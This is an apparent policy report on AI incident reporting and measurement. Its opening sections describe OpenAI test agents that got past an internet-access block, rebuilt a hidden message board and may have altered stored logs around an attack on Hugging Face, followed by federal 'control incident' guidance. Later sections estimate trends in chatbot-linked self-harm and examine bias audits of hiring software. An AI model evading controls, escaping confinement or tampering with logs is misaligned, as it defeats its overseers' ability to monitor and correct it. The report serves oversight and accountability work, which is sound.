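The message board's records may have been altered, because agents had gained control of the systems that stored them by the time OpenAI copied them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but couldn't be sure. A log is much better evidence if the agent can't write to it, and better still if somebody else holds a second copy. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. An investigator can compare such a log with the developer's transcripts. A command that appears in only one of them may be fake,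 or may be missing from the other.

According to The Decoder, METR also thinks investigators should be able to rerun every model involved in an incident under similar conditions, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. For some incidents, METR would also like developers to retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That could be very expensive, so few incidents would justify it.

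Keeping these records also creates risks, because agents' logs can contain customers' private data, passwords and trade secrets. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. A developer could keep the full logs under restricted access and publish only a summary, as long as someone independent can inspect the originals.

### The US federal process

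No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. An agent's escape during a test may not trigger either requirement.

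In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

The day after that appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance defines two kinds of event:

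- A **control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A **control near miss** is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

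Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had something to share two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent tried and failed to get around the block on internet access, which looks like a near miss. On 26 May other agents succeeded, which was probably a control incident. Neither event would have met California's threshold. Companies may still disagree about what counts as "significant" or "reasonably foreseeable", in which case their totals would not be comparable.

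The guidance treats an agent differently if an attacker has manipulated it. If somebody hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the primary cause is the attacker, so the event isn't a control incident. The damage may look the same in both cases, and a company may not know which kind of incident it has until it reads the agent's logs. The guidance therefore asks companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, and find the root cause. It also asks them to strengthen their controls before restarting the system. OpenAI made some changes before it resumed its tests on 7 July, but it didn't yet understand how the agents were communicating, and the agents rebuilt their message board the next day.

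The guidance lets companies share both kinds of event with NIST, the NSA and CISA but doesn't require it. Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are also the riskiest to write, because a candid account of what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI conceded in its August report that early signals could have prompted a faster response, and California sued the company over its safeguards less than three months later. The lawsuit may not rely on that concession, but other companies' lawyers will probably have noticed it. A near-miss report is a dated record that the company knew about a danger. An inspector would need that record to measure how long the company took to give notice after detecting the danger, but a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to create it.

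## Chatbots and self-harm: measuring a trend without mandatory reports

The same fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording harm to their own users. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, blames this fear for companies' reluctance to share incidents with the database.

The reporting laws for the most capable models poorly cover suicide and self-harm linked to chatbots. Anyone who wants to know whether this harm is rising has to estimate it from news stories, surveys and whatever companies choose to publish.

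### Why single reports miss this harm

A reporting deadline needs a starting date. A car crash provides one because it happens at a particular time, but a person in distress may exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot over several months, and no single message may look alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can seem harmless unless the system also has context from an earlier conversation. It therefore isn't clear which reply should set the starting date.

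The cause is also hard to establish. Many people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts already had them. Some would have come to harm anyway, and others may have sought help because the chatbot suggested it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and found that nobody could tell from a single interaction whether psychological harm would have happened without the AI. Courts are now considering that question. A California court has combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which asks readers to reserve judgment until the facts emerge.

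Often only the company has the evidence. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. None of them could have reported a bad reply they had never seen. Authorities can subpoena a company's records, but usually only after somebody suspects harm. Several states have subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

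Gomez and co-authors call harms like this "standing conditions" because they continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. A legal duty to report such a harm whenever it is present would apply indefinitely, but a duty that depends on a distinct event might never take effect.

### What the news-based databases contain

Two public collections gather AI incidents without relying on companies to report them. Mengesha and colleagues describe how each one works:

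| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Mostly news articles that contributors submit, plus some legal filings, academic articles and social media posts | Groups of articles from a news-monitoring platform |
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Language models |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Incidents, with hazards in a separate category |
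| Size in the first half of 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The totals differ partly because of how each collection handles repeated coverage. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a death in March, the resulting lawsuit in June and a magazine feature about it in November can become three incidents. It also includes general articles about a danger that describe no particular event. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions, so its count could change if a few of them changed their reading habits.

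An incident has to pass six filters before it appears in either collection. Somebody has to detect the harm, connect it with AI, record it and disclose it. Then the database has to find the account and judge that it fits the definition. Small differences at each stage add up. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases will appear in the database. If another has a 50% chance each time, fewer than 2% will. (Both percentages are invented.)

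Sudden, dramatic events reported in English are the most likely to be recorded, especially if the victim can attract attention. For example, a teenager's death in the United States that is followed by a lawsuit will probably be recorded, but the case of an adult in Peru who becomes steadily more isolated over a year of conversations with a chatbot in Spanish probably won't be.

### OpenAI's 0.15%

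The most direct measurement comes from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be nearly 1.3 million people a week, based on the figure of about 850 million weekly users that Mengesha and co-authors use for December 2025. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

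These figures measure exposure. They count people who may be at risk and are talking to ChatGPT, whether it helps them, harms them or makes no difference.

OpenAI defined the signs it was looking for, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians, and used a system to flag matching conversations. It acknowledged that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. It did not publish the system's error rates, which matter a great deal when measuring something so rare.

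Suppose that 1,000 of every million users show signs of suicidal intent. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%, and nearly half of those flagged will be false alarms. If an update halves the false alarms, the measured share drops to 0.115%, a fall of almost a quarter, although the users haven't changed.

A classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, can also underestimate how serious content is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's safeguards had sometimes failed to block content for this reason.

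OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with this one, and it doesn't appear to have published another by early December 2026. Its February 2026 update gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but didn't update the share of users at risk, and its May update reported only improvements on internal tests. In October, OpenAI published its first report on teenage users, who it said spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That figure helps measure exposure but doesn't show whether more of them are in danger.

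### A question with four parts

Mengesha and co-authors developed a method for estimating a trend from incomplete sources like these. The analyst first writes a monitoring question in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For self-harm, they filled in the four parts as follows:

| Part | Self-harm case |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
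| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The AI encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | A calendar year, comparing 2024 with 2025 |

The risk event is a bad reply from a chatbot, whether or not it leads to an injury. A question about teenagers who died would require different data and have a different answer.

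The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, because the number of reports depends on both and on the reporting rate. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers. The best is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, the second is a combination of several partial sources, and the third is a plausible range given by experts. In the fourth, the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, and the analyst should decline to give an estimate.

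The trajectory depends on whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling:

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If either direction is too uncertain, the answer is "unclassifiable". Total harm can still be growing when the trajectory is "mitigating".

### How 12 matches became 110,025 harms

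The researchers first looked for documented cases. They had a language model check which entries in the AI Incident Database matched their question and estimate how many harms each entry described. For the OECD monitor, they also checked the matches by hand to remove duplicates and general articles.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
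| AI Incident Database: estimated harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | about 5,000–55,000 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | about 10 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases left after inspection | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database were about individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six covered individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three were general accounts: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, OpenAI's statement about users showing signs of suicidal thoughts, and a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

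The last two accounts produced almost the whole jump. One of them exists because OpenAI published a figure, so greater disclosure by the company made the harm count look worse. OpenAI's figure also described people at risk, most of whom may have received an appropriate reply.

The number of individual cases rose from two to six, which is too few to establish a trend. Under the researchers' procedure, analysts abstain when either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. The researchers treat the counts as a minimum, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number documented. Even this minimum requires care when an entry covers a safety test or a general warning.

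### From 2.4 million bad replies to 4 million

No source directly counts these conversations, so Mengesha and co-authors combined several partial sources. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% who are in the United States, and scaled up to include other chatbots using each company's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

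Next, they assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week throughout both years. That gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, so exposure tripled.

To estimate harm, they used the results of OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They took the share of undesired replies to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced its default model. Multiplying these shares by the monthly conversations gave 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The change in the harm rate is therefore

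$$\frac{4/12}{2.4/4} = \frac{0.33}{0.60} \approx 0.56$$

The share of relevant conversations with a bad reply fell by about 44%, while the number of bad replies rose by about two thirds. The researchers classified the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence.

The absolute numbers are probably much too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates do not represent normal use. It also counted replies as "undesired" if they fell short of its standards, even if they did not encourage self-harm. The trend can still be right if the rate of undesired replies fell by the same proportion in real use as in the tests.

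OpenAI's other results allow a partial check. The shares above imply that undesired replies fell by 87% between GPT-4o, the older default model, and the October 2025 model, but clinicians who graded replies from both found a drop of only 52%. If the share had been 29% from August onwards, in line with the clinicians' result, the harm rate would have fallen by about 30% instead of 44%, and the trajectory would still be mitigating.

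Using 0.15% for both years does not affect the harm rate, because the same share goes into both harm and exposure and cancels out, but it does affect the totals. If people became twice as likely to discuss suicide with chatbots between the two years, exposure rose sixfold and bad replies more than tripled.

Applying ChatGPT's results to every chatbot is a bigger risk. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Services like it are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Replies on these services could have become worse while the overall average improved.

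Annual totals also hide what happened within 2025. The same inputs give roughly 640,000 bad replies in July and 125,000 in December, and the December figure is about the same as that for January 2024. Harm was higher in 2025 as a whole but had dropped steeply by December. Mengesha and co-authors acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

### How certain the classification is

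Each estimate in the method has an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the analyst is 95% confident that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. The researchers chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges by computer and classified each set. They reported weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

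The large unclassifiable share comes mainly from a deliberate adjustment. With the uncertainty factors applied, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 13.5%. The method uses the difference, about 69%, as its measure of confidence in the direction. It divides that 69% between mitigating and escalating, and counts the rest as unclassifiable. This prevents a nearly even split between rising and falling draws from looking like a finding, but the uncertainty factors are themselves rough judgements.

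Better data allow a firmer answer. For automated vehicles, the researchers used federal crash reports and gave the harm counts a factor of only 1.1. Crashes rose from 537 to 1,021 while estimated mileage more than tripled, and the researchers gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. Part of the fall in crashes per mile may still be due to the narrower reporting rules that took effect in June 2025. The researchers found three of their other cases unclassifiable: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams.

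None of these estimates includes people whom chatbots helped. A full account would subtract the harm that chatbots prevented, which is at least as hard to measure as the harm they caused.

### What companion chatbots must report in California

California has chosen to collect annual totals. SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for personal conversation and company. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to a crisis line or similar service. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

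The report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and the operator's procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. It contains no personal information about users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The office will post the data on its website, according to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. The first reports will cover 2026, so nobody will be able to compare two years until mid-2028.

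A referral count is easy to report but hard to interpret. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations a year. If the chatbot refers users to a crisis line in half of those conversations, the operator reports 5,000 referrals. If better detection raises that share to 90% the next year, the operator reports 9,000. The count has risen by 80% because the chatbot became safer. An operator whose chatbot never recognises a crisis would report zero.

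An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful figures. It required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a California Legislature analysis. The second count comes much closer to measuring harm. An outsider could have used the first count and the number of referrals to calculate what share of detected cases led to a referral. That version also required regular independent audits. By September 2025, the bill's reporting section required only the referral count and the procedures.

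It is also unclear how much of the market the law will reach. A California Legislature analysis distinguished companion services such as Replika and Character.AI from general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. But people also use the general-purpose models for emotional support. In an October 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and co-authors, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly.

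### Acting when a rate crosses a limit

Under tolerance-based monitoring, a company would continuously measure the rate of a particular harm, and would have to report and investigate if the rate crossed a limit set in advance. Gomez and co-authors take the idea from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a tolerance.

The proposal has three steps. Companies and regulators first agree on what to count. Companies then measure it continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots. Finally, somebody sets the limits, which could cover a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a fixed maximum.

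Agreeing on what to count is difficult. Gomez and co-authors report that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI's 0.07% figure covers only psychosis and mania. OpenAI's separate figure for suicidal planning is twice as high. Anthropic's published measure of "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its model Claude overlaps only partly with OpenAI's categories.

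Suppose that clinicians grade a random sample of 2,000 relevant conversations each month, and that 5% normally contain a bad reply. The standard error, a measure of how much the sample varies by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.49 \text{ percentage points}$$

A limit three standard errors above normal would be about 6.5%, or 130 bad replies. If an update raises the true rate to 8%, the next sample has a better than 99% chance of reaching the limit. If the rate rises gradually to 6%, a single month's sample has only about a 19% chance of reaching it. Twelve months of samples combined would almost certainly reveal the increase, because the larger sample lowers the limit to about 5.4%. A system therefore needs a rule for gradual increases as well as one for spikes.

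A limit based on the normal rate allows that rate to continue, however bad it is. If 5% of suicidal users already receive a dangerous reply, a regulator may want a fixed maximum well below that. Rates also don't account for growth in use, so the regulator may want to limit the total too.

Detection systems will keep changing, as OpenAI warned. A company can keep its figures comparable over time by running the old and new systems on the same conversations for a few months and publishing both sets of results.

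If the law fixed the definition, the sample and the limit, crossing the limit would be an observable trigger, and nobody would have to prove what caused any particular death.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and measuring self-harm linked to chatbots means examining those conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that read users' messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. If users learn that strangers may read their chats, some will stop confiding in chatbots. Those users may lose a source of help, and the measured rate of self-harm will fall even though nobody is safer.

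The strongest reply to the privacy objection is that companies already scan conversations for danger, so counting the results adds little intrusion. The authority needs only totals, and graders can work from a small sample of conversations with names removed.

Removing names means that a grader who sees that someone is about to die can't send help. A company could reduce this risk by drawing the sample only after its ordinary safety system has dealt with urgent cases. That system would still miss some urgent cases, which are the ones the sample is meant to find.

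### Whether companies can measure themselves

OpenAI chose the definitions, tests and date for its 2025 figures, which it published alongside news of an improvement. It could stop publishing at any time without breaking a rule. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to prefer a narrow definition of harm.

Outside tests offer one check, but a recent dispute shows their limits. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that no alert reached the parent when its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that the system sent only two alerts across 450 prompts.

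OpenAI replied that links between accounts can take several hours to become active, so most tests had probably finished before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the institute, answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and none had produced a timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered one. OpenAI's records of when each link became active could probably settle much of this, but the testers don't have them.

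Outsiders can still measure how a chatbot's behavior changes over time by repeating the same test conversations at regular intervals. These tests don't show how many real users have such conversations. Surveys can provide a partial estimate without the company's help, though people may not admit to suicidal thoughts.

An auditor with access to a company's data could draw a fresh random sample of conversations and have independent clinicians grade them. The clinicians would sometimes disagree, as experts did in OpenAI's own reviews, where they reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. The auditor would need several graders for each conversation and the same grading rules every year.

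California legislators returned to the idea of audits in SB 1119, a later bill on children's use of companion chatbots. The bill included annual independent audits when a Senate committee considered it, according to the California Legislature. The Assembly passed an amended version on 31 August 2026 and sent it back to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

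## Hiring software: discrimination that shows only in totals

Unlike a chatbot user, who sees the harmful reply, a job applicant rejected by software usually sees only a polite email. Suppose a retailer uses a program to score CVs and interviews everyone who scores 65 or more. A woman with five years' experience scores 61. She doesn't know her score, the cut-off or who got an interview. Even if the retailer showed her all of this, the decision would probably look ordinary, because some men also scored 61 and plenty of women scored above 65.

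A hiring program may discriminate by giving women slightly lower scores than equally qualified men. More women then fall below the cut-off, but the gap appears only when somebody compares the results for all the women with those for all the men. Reporting large-scale discrimination under the EU's AI Act depends on the same comparison.

### The impact ratio

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the retailer interviews 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, then

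$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{40\%}{50\%} = 0.8$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to look closer. The ratio alone can't prove discrimination or rule it out.

The gap could also be chance. A standard test divides the difference between the two selection rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

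$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the rate for both groups together (45%). Analysts usually treat a *z* above about 2 as hard to explain by chance.

| Applicants in each group | Men and women selected | Impact ratio | *z* | Chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal |
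|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 and 40 | 0.8 | 1.4 | About 16% |
| 1,000 | 500 and 400 | 0.8 | 4.5 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

The ratio and the test can give opposite results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes two made-up audits that show this. In one, which uses records from several employers, the software selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants. The ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference is statistically significant (*z* is about 2.6). In the other, a single employer's software gives above-median scores to 16 of 32 Black applicants and 18 of 28 Hispanic applicants. The ratio is 0.78, which fails the rule, but the difference is not statistically significant (*z* is 1.1).

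### What pooled records can reveal

An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants can't tell whether a modest gap in selection rates comes from a biased program or from chance. If ten such employers use the same program and get the same results, their combined records cover 1,000 applicants of each sex, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the ten would have had anything to report from its own records. The software's vendor may be the only organisation that holds all of them.

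But an analyst can't simply add the records together. Suppose two employers each treat men and women identically, but one is much harder to get into:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Employer B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 0.54 |

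The combined ratio is low only because more women applied to the employer that rejects most people. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to compare men and women within each employer and then combine the differences. Pooling can also hide discrimination if only one of ten employers has set up the program badly.

### New York City's yearly audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of comparison. The city passed it in 2021 and began applying it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

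An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Violations carry a penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The summary must include the number of applicants and the selection rates, so readers can test whether differences between groups could be due to chance. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' records only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply.

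For software that scores applicants instead of selecting them, the city's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss discrimination among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 30/70, or 0.43.

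The law's biggest weakness is how it defines the tools it covers. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. If our retailer gives the program's score and a manager's opinion equal weight, it doesn't need an audit. A competitor that uses the same program but gives the score 60% of the weight does need one. Applicants and others outside the company can't see the weights.

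There was a reason to limit the definition, since one consultant wrote in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the law as worded could cover "virtually any test". But the limited definition makes the duty hard to audit. Although it has a named duty-holder, a deadline, a public record and an enforcement agency, whether the duty applies at all depends on the employer's own account of how it makes decisions.

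### 18 audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers about anything they had missed.

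| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. An employer could also have hidden a bad audit or posted a good one where the students didn't find it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to publish one, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere.

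The published results were mostly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Part of the gap arises because one tool can have dozens of ratios and fails if any one of them is low. But selective publication could also easily produce such results. If half of 100 audited tools failed, and employers published 40 of the good audits and one of the bad ones, 98% of the published audits would be good.

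The researchers found one employer that had taken its audit down before the study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply to their questions, and it may have taken the audit down because it had stopped using the tool.

*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then check whether the law applied by looking at the software.

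### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received only two during that period.

Part of the reason was that complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But a perfect helpline wouldn't have produced many more complaints, because applicants rarely know they have anything to complain about.

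The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 were on lists of companies that had published audits, so neither review could find a company that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, since the department had hardly looked. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

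The department now has a new commissioner, more money and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. To find hidden audits, the department would have to contact employers that have posted nothing and ask what software they use and how they use it.

### Colorado's duty to report discrimination

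Colorado chose event reports in its 2024 AI act, which would have required companies to notify the state's attorney general of "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A company can report discrimination only if it knows about it, but the act would also have required yearly impact assessments, which might have led companies to look for it.

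Nobody ever had to file a report under Colorado's 2024 AI law. The legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. The attorney general said he would not enforce the law while a replacement was pending, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As of late November, the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

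The new law does not require companies to notify the attorney general of discrimination or carry out impact assessments, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Instead, companies must tell people when software will influence an important decision about them. If the outcome is bad, companies must explain the software's role and offer a human review (DLA Piper, 2026). Illinois's draft rules on AI in employment also seem to favour notices over mandatory audits, according to the National Law Review.

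These rights could help an applicant whose CV the software misread, but they are poorly suited to finding discrimination. A person who reviews the case of the woman who scored 61 will see an ordinary decision, just as she would. A hundred careful reviewers could each conclude the same while the program kept marking women down. The new law does require companies to keep records, so the attorney general might be able to make the comparison, but only if those records include applicants' sex and race.

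### Following discrimination over several years

A yearly audit avoids the main problem with counting reports because it covers everyone the software assessed. The analyst knows how many people were exposed, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. New York's summaries include numbers of applicants, so readers can see how many people a gap affects. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, 1,000 female applicants receive 100 fewer interviews than they would at the men's rate. If 3,000 women apply the next year and the rates stay the same, they receive 300 fewer, although the ratio of the two rates is still 0.8.

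Small changes are hard to detect, even with good records. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each year, and the software improves so that the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.85. A change of that size could easily be due to chance. Each group would need about 5,000 applicants a year for the change to be even borderline statistically significant.

New York makes it harder than necessary to compare audits from year to year. Employers have to post only their latest audit, and the city keeps no central collection, so last year's figures can disappear. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit may also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the summary discloses the omission. An apparent improvement could therefore come from a change in the data. A public archive and a fixed method would solve much of this at little cost.

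Audits are also slow. If an update makes a program biased the day after an audit, the program could run for almost a year before the next one. Event reports are faster when somebody notices a clear fault. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An applicant could expose a rule like that by applying twice with different birth dates, but a New York audit could miss it because the law doesn't require auditors to compare age groups.

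Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring employers or vendors to calculate the ratio more often and report when it falls below a set limit, as in the tolerance-based monitoring proposed for chatbots. The limit would have to allow for chance, or small employers would often have to report drops that were only chance.

### Cost, missing data and lawsuits

Employers have to pay an auditor every year, and a small employer with 200 applicants may learn little from auditing its own data. Pooled audits help with both problems because one audit can serve many of a vendor's customers. Businesses also object to the cost of Colorado's narrower law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, and asked for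 at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules.

An auditor can't calculate a ratio without knowing applicants' sex and race, and many applicants don't give them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements and reliability among the difficulties they met in automating these audits. In the city's pooled example, the ratio for women is 0.98, but the auditor left out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. In the very unlikely case that all 250 were women and the software rejected every one, the ratio would be 0.81. The summary has to include the number of unknowns, but it doesn't have to include how many of them were selected. Adding their selection rate would narrow the uncertainty.

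Auditors may also skip the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audits in *Null Compliance* omitted 20% of their ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. The rule prevents unreliable ratios based on a handful of people. The summary must still give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. A reader could combine several years of these figures to get a more reliable ratio, but only if somebody has kept the old summaries.

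The strongest objection is legal exposure. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. An employer caught hiding the audit could face up to $547,500 a year in city fines, but a discrimination case could cost much more. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential.

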